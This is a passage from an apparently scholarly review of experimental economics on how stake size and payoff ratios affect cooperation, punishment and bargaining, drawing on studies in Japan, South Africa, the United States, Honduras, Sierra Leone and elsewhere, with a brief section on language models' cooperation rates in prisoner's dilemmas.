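The results do not fit a steady decline of that kind. The games for 300 yen came first, fourth and seventh, and cooperation in them was 84.6%, 90.8% and 81.8%. People who had just refused to give 1,500 yen went back to cooperating when the next game was for 300. Order could still have had a subtler effect, since participants may have felt more generous at the start of each new role than by its third game. The second experiment removed this problem by randomising the order of the stakes, and the effect of stake size was still strong. But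 the students in it always chose at the same time as their partner, so fear of exploitation could have influenced their choices. The evidence against fear comes from the experiment with a fixed order, so repeating its second-mover game with the stakes in random order would address both problems at once.

The single game for 1,000 yen is hard to compare with the others because participants could give any multiple of 100 yen, whereas in the other games they gave all or nothing. On average they gave 31.9% of the money. Yamagishi and colleagues compare this figure with the cooperation rates in the first experiment and find it fairly close to the rate at 1,500 yen, but those rates are the share of people who cooperated, not the average share of money given. In the 1,000-yen game, 9% of participants gave everything, 35% gave nothing, and 56% gave something in between. If those 56% had had to choose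 between all and nothing, the cooperation rate could have been anywhere from 9% to 65%.

Even the top of that range is well below the 84.6% who cooperated at 300 yen, so the claim that a relatively low stake raises cooperation still holds. The claim that a relatively high stake does not reduce it is much less secure. Cooperation at 1,500 yen was at least 39%, which could be far above the rate in a comparable single game or well below it. If it was below, then having seen lower-stakes dilemmas makes people less cooperative in a high-stakes one, and experiments with a single stake overestimate cooperation at high stakes.

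### One stake or several

In a between-subject design, each participant plays for only one stake and the experimenter compares groups, while in a within-subject design each participant plays for several stakes. Yamagishi and colleagues reviewed earlier work on stakes in economic games and found that nearly all of it was between-subject. Most of it showed little effect for sums of up to a few weeks' wages. The one within-subject study they knew of, an ultimatum game with sums of up to 20 months of a student scholarship, found a substantial effect.

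Statistical sensitivity can't explain the contrast. Within-subject experiments are better at detecting small effects, because each person serves as her own comparison, but a fall of 40 percentage points would show up reliably in a comparison of two groups of a few dozen people each, and many between-subject experiments have been larger than that. People copying their own earlier choices can't explain the contrast either. *Heuristics guide the implementation of social preferences in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* (2014) reports that one decision about cooperation can influence the next, which makes it hard to measure how the payoffs affect someone who plays several games. But people who repeat their previous choice respond less to a change in the stake, so this influence would have hidden part of the effect.

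A more likely explanation is that a single sum is hard to judge. Someone offered 1,000 yen in a laboratory has little reason to regard it as a lot or a little, so she does what she would do in most situations of that type. Once she has seen 300 and 1,500 yen, she can compare them. On this view, a between-subject experiment measures how people behave when they know of only one stake, whereas a within-subject experiment measures how they respond to a change they can see.

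The within-subject design looks closer to the position of a decision maker who has dealt with smaller dilemmas before and now faces a much bigger one. If so, her record in the smaller dilemmas would be a poor guide to what she will do. The figures for simultaneous choices imply that a Tokyo resident who cooperated at 300 yen may have had as little as a 47% chance of cooperating at 1,500 yen. For a second mover facing a cooperator, the chance was at least 67%. People who cooperated at the high stake were also much more likely to cooperate in the single game, so what someone did the last time the stake was high is more informative than a long record of cooperating at low stakes.

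The resemblance is only partial. The Tokyo residents made all their choices in one session, and a small good deed done years ago may not ease anyone's conscience today. They played each game with a different partner and learned what that partner had done only when they moved second. Outside the laboratory, someone who has been through smaller dilemmas has usually learned whether the other side keeps its word, and a partner who has cooperated before may seem safer to trust when the stakes rise. The amounts were also tiny. The highest stake was five times the lowest in the first experiment and four times the lowest in the second, and no participant could lose more than about $12.50 in a game. It is not known whether the effect would be stronger at a thousand times the usual stake or would level off.

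Later experiments with people have done little to settle the question, because they have mostly varied the proportions between the payoffs instead of their scale. Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022), in *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, ran a within-subject experiment of this kind online, with 138 American workers and 152 British students. More than 70% of each group changed their response as second movers at least once across eight games. This supports the view that conditional cooperation depends on the game as well as the person, but it doesn't replicate the effect of scale. *Economic Games on the Internet* compares online games played for no money with games played for $1 and reports no significant difference in contributions to a public good. The result is a useful check on online experiments with low stakes, but $1 is too little to show what happens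 at high stakes.

### Language models at different stakes

Polachek and colleagues also gave the students' game to four language models, all now obsolete. According to the working version, *Homo-Silicus* (2024), cooperation rose from 53% at 100 yen to 64% at 400 yen for ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo and from 57% to 65% for Gemini 1.0 Pro, whereas the students cooperated less at higher stakes. ChatGPT-4.0 and DeepSeek-R1 nearly always defected. Every model except DeepSeek-R1 cooperated most in whichever game came first, whatever its stake.

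In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), Han, Huynh and colleagues tested five newer models in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, multiplying the payoffs by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91% depending on the factor, while Claude Haiku 4.5's stayed between 37% and 45%. GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated more as the payoffs grew, and Qwen3 slightly less. The largest changes came at the low end of the scale, where many payoffs were fractions, and Han and colleagues suggest the way models process fractions may be part of the reason. The payoffs were only numbers in a prompt, so the experiment is better evidence about sensitivity to wording than about how an AI agent would act with a real fortune at stake.

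## Relative temptation compared with absolute stake size

Yamagishi and colleagues varied the size of the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma while keeping the ratios between them fixed. Most research on payoffs has instead varied the ratios and kept the stakes at a few dollars. On nearly every theory, raising the temptation payoff alone should reduce cooperation. In experiments it has done so only under some conditions, and researchers disagree about which payoffs matter most.

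### Six indices that ignore scale

The normalised gain is what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, divided by R − P, the difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The normalised loss is what a player loses by cooperating with a defector, also divided by R − P. The K index, which the psychologist Anatol Rapoport described in 1967, divides R − P by the difference between the best and worst payoffs. It lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means a milder conflict between self-interest and the common interest. In *Risk and Temptation*, Mengel (2018) uses indices of risk, temptation and efficiency, each expressing the difference between two payoffs as a share of the larger one.

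| Index | Formula | 30, 20, 10, 0 | The same in millions | T raised to 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised gain | (T − R)/(R − P) | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Normalised loss | (P − S)/(R − P) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| K | (R − P)/(T − S) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Risk | (P − S)/P | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Temptation | (T − R)/T | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Efficiency | (R − P)/R | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Multiplying every payoff by a million changes none of the indices, because the top and bottom of each fraction grow by the same factor. Raising T from 30 to 35 increases the normalised gain and Mengel's temptation index, lowers K, and leaves the other three indices unchanged because their formulas do not contain T. The minimum discount factor for cooperation in endlessly repeated play depends only on the normalised gain, g, and equals g/(1 + g).

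Games with the same K can give players different incentives to defect. With payoffs of 30, 25, 15 and 0, K is again 0.33, but a player gains only 5 by defecting on a cooperator and loses 15 by cooperating with a defector. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, someone who only slightly dislikes being ahead (a β of 0.2) would cooperate with a cooperator in this game but not in the one with payoffs of 30, 20, 10 and 0.

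Mengel's indices have a different weakness. Adding the same amount to every payoff changes them. The public goods game that Fischbacher and colleagues ran in Zurich had payoffs of 44, 32, 20 and 8, which are 30, 20, 10 and 0 multiplied by 1.2, plus 8. The normalised gain, the normalised loss and K are the same for both sets of payoffs, but with the Zurich payoffs Mengel's risk is 0.6 instead of 1, her temptation 0.27 instead of 0.33 and her efficiency 0.38 instead of 0.5. For a company, her indices would depend on whether one counted this year's profit or the value of the whole firm.

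### Mengel's comparison of published games

Mengel gathered 96 prisoner's dilemma studies, some of which she ran herself, with more than 3,500 participants in total. The index that best predicted how often people cooperated was risk in one-shot games and temptation in games with a fixed number of rounds.

Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, reproduce her estimates for the 73 games that people played only once or with changing partners. The predicted cooperation rate is

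0.370 − 0.255 × risk + 0.003 × temptation + 0.291 × efficiency

For payoffs of 30, 20, 10 and 0, the predicted cooperation rate is 26%, whether the unit is a cent or a million dollars. If a cooperator who meets a defector gets 5 instead of nothing, the risk index halves and the prediction rises to 39%. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator rises from 30 to 35, the prediction stays at 26%. The three indices account for about a third of the variation in cooperation between the games.

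It makes sense that temptation matters more in repeated play, where later rounds have to outweigh the immediate gain from defecting, T − R. In the working paper version, Mengel (2015) reports that temptation reduced cooperation less in longer games. She also found that people cooperated more with a fixed partner than with strangers only when risk was high and temptation low.

Mengel concludes in LSE Business Review that people usually fail to cooperate because they fear being the "sucker", not because they are greedy, and that policymakers would do better to reduce the risk than the temptation. One of her examples is the game show *Golden Balls*, where splitting carries no monetary risk and contestants split surprisingly often. The normalised gain is 1, the normalised loss is 0 and K is 0.5, whatever the size of the jackpot.

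### Changing one proportion at a time

The published games that Mengel compared differ in their instructions and participants as well as their payoffs. Gächter and colleagues therefore ran three experiments, with 1,993 participants in all. They used only games in which two cooperators earn more in total than a defector and the cooperator she exploits (2R > T + S).

In their first main experiment, mutual cooperation always paid 500 points. T was 600 or 800, P was 200 or 400, and they chose S so that the eight games covered every combination of low and high risk, temptation and efficiency. The participants were 162 students at the University of Nottingham and 160 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They played all eight games without learning any results until the end, and were paid for one game chosen at random. The students earned £4.79 on average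 and the workers $5.00. In the second main experiment, 1,609 workers each played one of the eight games and earned $3.13 on average.

The table shows the average change in cooperation, in percentage points, across the four pairs of games that differ in only one index.

| Change in the game | Students, eight games each | Workers, eight games each | Workers, one game each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation from 0.17 to 0.38 | −9 | −11 | 0 |
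| Efficiency from 0.20 to 0.60 | +10 | +5 | +8 |
| Risk from 0.55 to 0.90 | −2 | −3 | −1 |

In the regressions, efficiency had a significant effect on cooperation in every group, while risk had no significant effect in any group. Temptation had a significant effect among people who played all eight games but not among those who played one. In a preliminary experiment, in which 62 students played 15 games and cooperation ranged from 37% to 77%, only efficiency had a significant effect. Gächter and colleagues therefore describe the rise of cooperation with efficiency as their most robust finding.

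An early version of the paper, *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2020), reported that temptation had the largest effect. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2021) still emphasised temptation over risk in *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*. The effect of temptation disappeared in a later experiment in which each person played a single game.

### What the efficiency result means

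In these eight games, the payoff for mutual cooperation (R) stayed at 500. Efficiency rose because the payoff for mutual defection (P) fell from 400 to 200, and people cooperated more when P was lower. In an earlier experiment by Engel and Zhurakhovska, which Gächter and colleagues review, each participant played 11 games that differed only in P, and cooperation also fell as P rose.

When Gächter and colleagues lowered P, they also had to lower S to keep the risk index constant. This halved the points that a cooperator lost to a defector, from 220 to 110 in some games and from 360 to 180 in others. The efficiency effect could be an effect of risk if people think about risk in points instead of percentages. That is unlikely to be the main explanation, because lowering S alone increased the same loss by almost two thirds and changed cooperation very little.

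A more serious limitation is that, among workers, a worse outcome from mutual defection encouraged cooperation mainly when the temptation to defect on a cooperator was low. Among workers who played one game, lowering P raised cooperation by 14 percentage points in both pairs of games where T was 600. Where T was 800, it raised cooperation by 3 points in one pair and not at all in the other. With about 200 people per game, chance would rarely produce a contrast that large. Among workers who played all eight games, cooperation rose by 9 and 12 points when T was 600, but rose by 2 points in one pair and fell by 2 in the other when T was 800. Only the students responded to efficiency at both levels of temptation.

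Dislike of inequality does not fully explain why P matters. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, the β a player needs to cooperate with someone who is certain to cooperate depends on T, R and S but not on P. Gächter and colleagues suggest several other motives, including a wish to maximise the pair's total earnings, a sense that cooperating is right, and "team reasoning", in which a player asks what the two of them should do together. They did not design the experiments to separate these motives.

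Payoffs also affected how likely participants thought the other player was to cooperate. Those who played all eight games gave lower estimates when temptation was high and higher ones when efficiency was high. Gächter and colleagues calculate that these expectations account for 15% to 21% of the effect of temptation and 23% to 37% of the effect of efficiency. They assume that nothing else influences both expectations and choices. But people who have decided to defect may justify their choice by saying that the other player will defect too, in which case the true shares are smaller.

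### Why temptation mattered only to people who played several games

This result resembles the one from Japan, where payoff size had a large effect on people who played at several stake levels. Gächter and colleagues explain their result by salience. A payoff of 800 for defecting on a cooperator stands out to someone who has just seen a game where it pays 600, but someone who sees only one game has nothing to compare it with.

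The explanation is plausible but incomplete. P changed from game to game as visibly as T did, yet people responded to P even when they saw only one game. Perhaps players naturally compare the two outcomes in which both get the same amount, and need a contrast between games before they pay much attention to T. Participants in the eight-game experiment may also have guessed that the researchers wanted them to react to the changing numbers, but that also doesn't explain why efficiency mattered when people saw only one game.

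Some of the workers who played one game may not have thought much about the payoffs. The two options were labeled A and B, and A was the cooperative choice for some people and the selfish one for others. Most of these workers seem to have expected the other player to choose A in either case. If many of them were inattentive, the experiment would underestimate the effect of temptation on people who study their payoffs carefully, as a company facing a large decision presumably would.

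Individual choices were also noisy. About a third of the people who played all eight games at least once cooperated when temptation was high but defected in an otherwise equivalent game where it was low. A quarter of the students and 17% of the workers defected in every game, while 8% of the students and 13% of the workers always cooperated. Changes in the averages therefore come from the roughly 70% who cooperated in some games and defected in others.

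### The disagreement about risk

Mengel found that risk was the best predictor of cooperation in one-shot games, but Gächter and colleagues found no effect of risk in any of their experiments. They attribute much of the difference to the games Mengel included.

Seven of her 73 games are not strict prisoner's dilemmas. Some are weak ones, like split-or-steal games. In two, S is higher than P, so a player who expects defection does better by cooperating. Without these seven games, the estimated effect of risk shrinks from −0.255 to −0.142. Gächter and colleagues also removed the games in which 2R is not greater than T + S. For the remaining 36 games, the estimate was −0.045, which is not significantly different from zero.

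The estimate was −0.178 in the 30 games that Gächter and colleagues removed at the second step. They suggest that risk may work differently in these games because one player exploiting the other produces at least as large a total payoff as mutual cooperation. Raising S makes cooperating less risky, but it also increases the total from exploitation, which may appeal to people who care about joint earnings.

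Removing the seven games weakens Mengel's conclusion considerably, but the second step is weaker evidence than it seems. With only 36 games, the estimate of −0.045 has a margin of error of about ±0.25, so the effect could still be as large as Mengel originally estimated. The difference between −0.045 and −0.178 could also easily be due to chance. The estimated effect of temptation in the same 36 games was −0.492, the largest of the three, but it was too imprecise to be statistically significant.

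The new experiments are better evidence than the re-analysis because they changed only risk. But they compared a risk index of 0.55 with one of 0.90, so a cooperator who met a defector always lost more than half of P. They do not show what happens when risk falls to zero, as it does on *Golden Balls*. The preliminary experiment tested a risk index as low as 0.04 and found no significant effect, but it had only 62 participants.

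Gächter and colleagues think that risk has little effect because it matters only to people who expect the other player to defect, and most of them want to defect anyway. People may also react to risk in opposite directions, and an average could hide both reactions. Two earlier sets of experiments that Gächter and colleagues review found that risk-averse people cooperated more in less risky games and risk-seeking people cooperated more in riskier ones. But the measure of riskiness in those experiments mixed risk with temptation and efficiency, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

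To encourage cooperation, Mengel recommends making it less risky, while Gächter and colleagues recommend widening the gap between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

### Hundreds of studies with the K index

Larger meta-analyses use K because it condenses all four payoffs into one number and also applies to public goods games. Yuan, Spadaro and colleagues (2022), in *Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?*, pooled 660 cooperation rates from 511 American studies with 63,342 participants. Jin, Spadaro and Balliet (2024), in *Institutions and Cooperation*, pooled 2,340 rates from studies with 229,528 participants, not limited to one country. Both teams found more cooperation in games with a higher K, but they drew on the same database, so their results are not independent.

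K has a modest effect on cooperation. Its coefficient, measured on the log odds of cooperating, is 0.44 in the American analysis and 0.887 in the larger one. If half the participants cooperate initially, raising K by 0.1 increases cooperation by about 1 percentage point according to the first estimate and 2 according to the second. Gächter and colleagues found a rise of about 3 points in their games. Their coefficient of 0.309 measures the change in the cooperation rate itself, so their effect is nearly three times as large as the American one, although they describe their coefficient as slightly lower than the American 0.44.

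K also explains little of the variation between studies. According to the supplement to *Institutions and Cooperation*, it accounts for 1.8%, compared with 3.4% for rewards and punishments and 3.6% for communication between participants. The estimated effect of K was about a fifth as large when participants could communicate as when they could not. Communication helped most when the conflict of interest was severe, which suggests that unfavourable payoff ratios need not prevent cooperation if the parties can talk.

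Comparing different studies may understate the effect of payoffs, because the studies differ in many other ways. Jin and colleagues also combined 74 comparisons from 43 studies in which experimenters had varied the conflict of interest. A greater conflict reduced cooperation by about half a standard deviation, which is roughly equivalent to the share of people cooperating falling from 50% to 30% when the choice is between cooperating and defecting. The true average effect is probably smaller, since tests for publication bias suggest that small studies with strong effects were overrepresented. Results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find a moderate effect in the opposite direction.

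Both meta-analyses compare games played for real rewards with games played for hypothetical ones, but neither estimates how the amount at stake affects cooperation. Yuan and colleagues found no significant difference in cooperation between hypothetical and monetary payments. Jin and colleagues also found none across studies, but in 32 comparisons within studies, real payment slightly increased cooperation. This is evidence against the idea that people cooperate in experiments only because nothing is at stake, but most of the payments were small.

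### Proportions or sums

When each person plays only one game, the relative sizes of the payoffs affect cooperation more than the absolute amounts, at least within the range that experimenters have tested. Among workers who played once, halving P, the payoff for mutual defection, raised cooperation by 8 percentage points. Raising T, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, had no effect, so efficiency (the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection) mattered more than temptation. Most experiments that gave each participant a single stake found that its size made little difference.

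When people play several games, the absolute size of the payoffs may matter more. Raising T from 600 to 800 tripled the gain from defecting on a cooperator, from 100 points to 300, and reduced cooperation by 9 to 11 percentage points. When Yamagishi and colleagues quadrupled every payoff, that gain quadrupled and cooperation among their Japanese students fell by about 40 percentage points, although all six indices stayed the same. The comparison is rough because the games and participants were different, but it shows that two games with the same K can produce very different behaviour.

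Gächter and colleagues also tested a limited range of payoff proportions. If no payoff is negative and 2R is greater than T + S, then T must be less than 2R, so a defector in their games always earned less than twice what each player earned when both cooperated. AI developers may be competing to win a market outright, and that prize could be many times what the companies would earn by sharing it.

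Few experiments vary both the proportions of the payoffs and their scale. Gächter and colleagues cite earlier work on public goods and trust games to argue that their results hold at higher stakes, but that work does not show whether temptation or efficiency has the same effect when the sums are large. A direct test could start with payoffs of 30, 20, 10 and 0 and change them in two ways, to 45, 30, 15 and 0, and to 35, 20, 10 and 0. Both changes raise the gain from defecting on a cooperator from 10 to 15, but only the second raises it relative to the other payoffs. If second movers weigh that gain against a fixed amount of guilt, they should return cooperation equally often in both new games. If they respond only to proportions, they should return it as often as before in the first new game and less often in the second. Running all three games for dollars and for a month's wages would show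 whether these responses change at high stakes.

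## Public goods contributions and punishment at higher stakes

Kocher and colleagues paid 120 high-school pupils in Cape Town either 1.5 or 7.5 rand per token and let them punish each other in one of two public goods games. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had tested the effect of stakes on both contributions and punishment before. They found no significant effect on either, though their experiment was too small to detect anything but a large change in punishment.

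### The Cape Town experiment

Each pupil received 20 tokens and chose how many to put in a common pot. Every token in the pot returned 0.5 tokens to each member of the group. The paper gives the group size as four, but the earnings it reports are possible only with groups of three. A follow-up, *Social Background, Cooperative Behavior, and Norm Enforcement* (Kocher, Martinsson and Visser, 2009), reports figures for one school that exactly match those from the low-stake session, and its instructions put pupils in groups of three.

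In a group of three, each member ends with 30 tokens if all three give everything and 20 if nobody gives. A member who keeps her tokens while the other two give everything ends with 40, and a member who gives everything while the others give nothing ends with 10. These payoffs are the familiar 30, 20, 10 and 0 with 10 added to each.

The pupils played this game once. Then, before learning the result, they played it again with new partners and a second stage, in which each pupil saw what the other two had given and could spend up to 10 tokens punishing each of them. Every token spent took three from the pupil punished. Half the pupils played at each stake. Both groups came from the same school, and their sessions overlapped so that they could not discuss the game with each other.

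| | 1.5 rand per token | 7.5 rand per token |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution without punishment | 34.4% | 32.9% |
| Average contribution with punishment | 41.2% | 40.9% |
| Pupils who punished | 25% | 17% |
| Average tokens spent on punishing each other member | 0.49 | 0.31 |

### What the high stake was worth

The high-stake pupils earned an average of 339 rand, roughly two to eight days' pay at casual wages. That is well short of the few weeks' wages that Yamagishi and colleagues gave as the upper end of the stakes in earlier experiments.

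It was probably worth less than that to these pupils. The school whose results match the low-stake session served a high-income neighbourhood with an average monthly income of 3,750 rand per head. The high-stake earnings were about 9% of that, or less than three days' income.

Earnings also overstate what a cooperator gave up, because pupils kept most of the money whatever they chose. A pupil who gave all 20 tokens got half of them back from the pot, so she lost 10 tokens, worth 15 rand in the low-stake session and 75 rand (about $12) in the high-stake one. The experiment therefore shows how pupils from fairly well-off families behaved when full cooperation cost them 2% of a month's income per head.

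### What the null result can exclude

With only 60 pupils at each stake, chance could have hidden a sizeable effect. In the earlier experiments in *Economists free ride, does anyone else?* (Marwell and Ames, 1981), the standard deviation of American pupils' contributions was about 31% of the endowment. If contributions varied about as much here, the margin of error on the difference between the two stakes is about 11 percentage points either way. Contributions without punishment could then have fallen by as much as 13 points, more than a third of their low-stake level. The result therefore rules out a collapse in contributions but not a moderate decline.

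The experiment rules out much less about punishment. About 15 of the 60 low-stake pupils punished someone, compared with about 10 of the 60 high-stake pupils. That is a fall of 8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so the data fit anything from a rise of 6 points to a fall of 23. A fall of 23 points would mean that almost nobody punished at the high stake.

There are some signs that the fall in punishment was real. Low-stake pupils punished more heavily when someone had given far less than they had, the behaviour punishment is supposed to deter. This is the only difference that Kocher and colleagues call remarkable. The high-stake average also includes one pupil who, probably by mistake, spent the maximum of ten tokens punishing someone who had given much more than she had. Without those ten tokens, the average drops from 0.31 to about 0.23, less than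 half the low-stake figure. However, Kocher and colleagues still found no significant difference when they left this pupil out.

If fewer pupils punished, the likely reason is that each token now cost them 7.5 rand. Fear of exploitation could not explain a fall in punishment, because pupils already knew what the others had given when they decided whether to punish, and the game ended after that decision.

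At the higher stakes, the average amount pupils spent on punishing each other group member rose from about 0.7 rand to 2.3 rand. If they had spent a fixed sum of money on punishment, the number of tokens spent would have fallen by four-fifths, to about 0.1 per group member. The best guess from these few pupils is that willingness to pay for punishment grows with the stake, but more slowly than the stake does.

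When punishment became possible, contributions rose by about 7 points at the low stake and 8 at the high stake. The pupils contributed before they had seen anyone punish, so they were responding to the punishment they expected. If the game had continued, high-stake pupils might have noticed that free riders usually went unpunished, and might then have contributed less.

Kocher and colleagues concluded that results from ordinary laboratory stakes also hold at considerable stakes, and probably at exceptionally high ones, citing evidence from an American game show. I think this conclusion is too strong, especially for punishment. Contestants on that show could not punish each other, so their behaviour doesn't show whether people would pay to punish free riders when a lot of money is at stake.

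### The same tokens in poorer schools

The follow-up study included three other Cape Town schools, all within 15 kilometres of each other, where pupils played the same games for 1.5 rand per token. Incomes differed so much that the same tokens were worth far more to some pupils than to others.

| School's community | Monthly income per head (rand) | Rand per token | Cost of giving everything, as a share of monthly income | Contribution without punishment | Tokens spent on punishing each other member |
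|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 3,750 | 1.5 | 0.4% | 34.4% | 0.49 |
| High income, high stake | 3,750 | 7.5 | 2.0% | 32.9% | 0.31 |
| Middle income | 1,100 | 1.5 | 1.4% | 42.6% | 0.62 |
| Low income, permanent housing | 374 | 1.5 | 4.0% | 46.7% | 2.09 |
| Low income, informal housing | 288 | 1.5 | 5.2% | 56.4% | 2.64 |

Relative to local income, pupils at the two poorest schools played for more than those in the high-stake session, yet they contributed more and punished several times as much. The communities differed in many other ways, so this is not a clean test of stakes. After Kocher and colleagues controlled for gender, trust, household background and similar factors, contributions no longer differed significantly between schools, but pupils at the two poorest schools still punished significantly more than those at the richest. The comparison at least shows that people may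 punish heavily even when it is expensive relative to their income.

But heavy punishment did not necessarily help cooperation. At the low-income school with permanent housing, pupils punished those who had given less than they had only slightly more severely than those who had given the same or more. At the poorest school, average earnings fell from 25.9 tokens without punishment to 4.5 with it. Everyone would have earned 20 if nobody had contributed or punished. With larger stakes, this kind of punishment would destroy more money even if people used it no more often.

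### Marwell and Ames's high-stakes experiment

The main evidence that contributions fall at higher stakes is older. In Marwell and Ames's basic experiment, 32 high-school pupils in Madison, Wisconsin, each received 225 tokens and decided by telephone how to invest them. A token they kept was worth one cent, while a token they put in the common pot returned an average of 2.2 cents, shared equally among what they were told was a group of 80. The pupils contributed 42% of their tokens.

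Marwell and Ames then multiplied the payoffs by five, so that a pupil could earn up to $33.25 by keeping everything while all the others gave. Contributions fell to between 28% and 35%, depending on the analysis. The range is wide because the results varied by interviewer, which happened in none of their other experiments. Marwell and Ames thought 35% was probably more accurate because it came from the more experienced interviewers.

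If the high-stakes experiment also had 32 participants, the margin of error on the fall is about 15 points, so even the larger estimate could be due to chance. Chance is a less convincing explanation, though, because average contributions never fell below 42% in about ten other versions of the game that Marwell and Ames ran with pupils and undergraduates. Only economics graduate students, at 20%, gave less than the high-stakes pupils, and they played for double the basic stake with no comparison group at the basic stake. A modest decline at the higher stake therefore seems more likely than not, but the problem with the interviewers makes its size uncertain.

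In another experiment in the series, however, Marwell and Ames invited 32 Madison pupils who had already played at the basic stake to play again for twice as much. They contributed 47%, about the same as first-time players. People in Tokyo who played for several stakes cooperated much less at the higher ones, but they played for all the stakes in one session, while the Madison pupils played on separate occasions. Marwell and Ames had also doubled the payoffs partly to make up for inflation, so the stakes in the second game may not have felt much higher.

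Contributing also cost more in Madison than in Cape Town. With 80 people sharing the pot, a Madison contributor got back less than 3% of what she put in, compared with half in Cape Town. Giving everything at the high stake therefore cost her about $11 of her $11.25. The Madison pupils may have been more sensitive to stakes because they got so little of each contribution back, although no experiment has compared the two cases directly.

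Marwell and Ames expected contributions to disappear if the stakes were high enough. They doubted that anyone would risk a certain $100,000 for a possible but unlikely $220,000. They did not regard this as a defence of the theory that everyone free rides, because that theory is supposed to hold for any amount people find meaningful.

### Several days' income in Honduras

Experiments in poor countries can offer larger stakes relative to income at a manageable cost. Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025), in *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, ran a ten-round public goods game with 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages. Participants earned between $3.75 and $11.09, roughly two to five days' income in places where people live on about $2 a day.

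Conditional cooperation was strong at these stakes. When the other members of a group gave more in one round, a participant raised their own contribution by nearly the same amount in the next. Groups tended to settle early into high or low contributions and stay there. If about 60% of members gave more than the average in the first few rounds, the group was very likely to finish with high contributions.

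Papamichalis and colleagues did not vary the stakes, but they found that neither household wealth nor food security reliably predicted villagers' contributions once they accounted for friendships and other social ties. The same payment means more to a poor household than to a richer one, so if contributions depended strongly on stakes relative to income, poorer villagers should have contributed differently. The finding is weak evidence against such a dependence, because most of the villagers were poor and wealth can affect generosity in other ways.

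Papamichalis and colleagues cite other field experiments, in China, Colombia and Cambodia, in which larger stakes combined with information about how others were doing did increase contributions. These increases can't be credited to the money alone, but they suggest that the effect of a higher stake may depend on what people know about each other.

### More than a month's wages in Sierra Leone

*Using Artefactual Field Experiments to Learn about the Incentives* (Voors, Turley et al., 2011) describes the closest thing to a public goods experiment with weeks of income at stake. In 2010, representatives of 632 households in villages near the Gola Forest in Sierra Leone each received 80,000 leones (about $20), more than a month's wages for unskilled work. They divided it anonymously between goods for their own household and a project for the whole village, giving an average of 25% to the project.

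The same households also played an ordinary three-player public goods game. Each player had five tokens, worth about $1.25 in total, and each token in the pot returned half its value to every player, as in Cape Town. Players gave two tokens on average, or 40%. The share they gave was therefore 15 percentage points lower when the endowment was 16 times as large.

The stake may not explain this gap, because the two decisions also differed in other ways. A village project has to serve far more than three people, so a donor's own share of the benefit may have been much smaller. Voors and colleagues presented the larger decision as livelihood support, and participants chose between kinds of aid rather than cash payments. The larger decision also may not have been a social dilemma for everyone, since some households may have valued the project more than anything they could have bought for themselves.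 The 25% still shows that people will give a substantial part of a month's wages to a common purpose, anonymously and without any threat of punishment.

The amounts people gave in the two decisions were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.04. *Exploring whether behavior in context-free experiments is predictive of behavior*, a later paper by Voors, Turley and colleagues, concludes that this casts doubt on using laboratory games to predict real-life behavior. A few choices measure a person's generosity imprecisely, which would weaken any correlation, but one this close to zero leaves little reason to expect the most cooperative players in a small game to be the most cooperative when a month's wages are at stake. The Tokyo experiments were also a reason for caution about judging people by what they do when cooperation costs them little.

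Voors and colleagues did not let villagers punish those who gave little, so the highest stake at which these studies have compared punishment of free riders is the one in Cape Town, where a pupil paid 7.5 rand, a little over a dollar, for each token she spent on punishing. Evidence about larger sums has to come from bargaining experiments, where refusing a low offer punishes the person who made it.

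## Bargaining, trust and giving with weeks or months of income at stake

Several economists ran experiments where wages were low so that people could play for weeks or months of income. Indonesia's income per head in 1994 was about $670 a year, less than 3% of the American figure. In *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, Cameron (1999) had students there bargain over roughly $100, three times what the average participant spent in a month. Others ran high-stakes experiments in Slovakia, Russia, Romania, India and Bangladesh. These experiments mostly studied bargaining, trust and giving rather than social dilemmas, but their results help to show whether people will still pay to punish a defector, or to repay a cooperator, when the sums are large.

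### Three games about dividing money

In the ultimatum game, a responder can refuse a proposer's offer, which leaves both with nothing. In the dictator game, the recipient cannot refuse. In the trust game, a sender passes money to a receiver, the experimenter multiplies it, usually by three, and the receiver returns as much as she likes.

The ultimatum, dictator and trust games all differ from a standard social dilemma, in which every player can gain by defecting. The ultimatum and dictator games divide a fixed sum, so cooperation cannot increase the players' combined earnings. The trust game is closer because sending money increases the total, but only the receiver can exploit the other player. The receiver is in much the same position as the second mover in a prisoner's dilemma after the first has cooperated.

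Gifts in the dictator game show how much people give up for someone else when the other person can't refuse the split. Offers in the ultimatum game reflect both generosity and fear of refusal. In the trust game, the amount a sender passes on depends partly on how much she expects to get back, and the amount a receiver returns shows whether she repays trust at her own expense.

Refusing an unfair offer is a form of costly punishment. If the total is M and the offer is a share s, refusing costs the responder sM and the proposer (1 − s)M. A responder who refuses a quarter of the total therefore destroys three dollars of the proposer's money for each dollar of her own. Kocher and colleagues used the same rate when they let pupils in Cape Town punish free riders. If M is multiplied by a thousand, the rate stays the same, but refusing costs a thousand times as much.

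| Country and game | Largest stake | Proposers, senders, employers or givers at higher stakes | Responders, receivers or workers at higher stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia, ultimatum | 62.5 hours' wages | Offered about the same share at first, less with experience | Refused less often |
| Indonesia, ultimatum | Three months' spending | Offered about the same share | Refused less often, on weak evidence |
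| France and Romania, ultimatum | Four months' income in Romania | Offered a larger share | Accepted smaller shares |
| India, ultimatum | 1,600 hours' wages | Offered a smaller share | Refused much less often |
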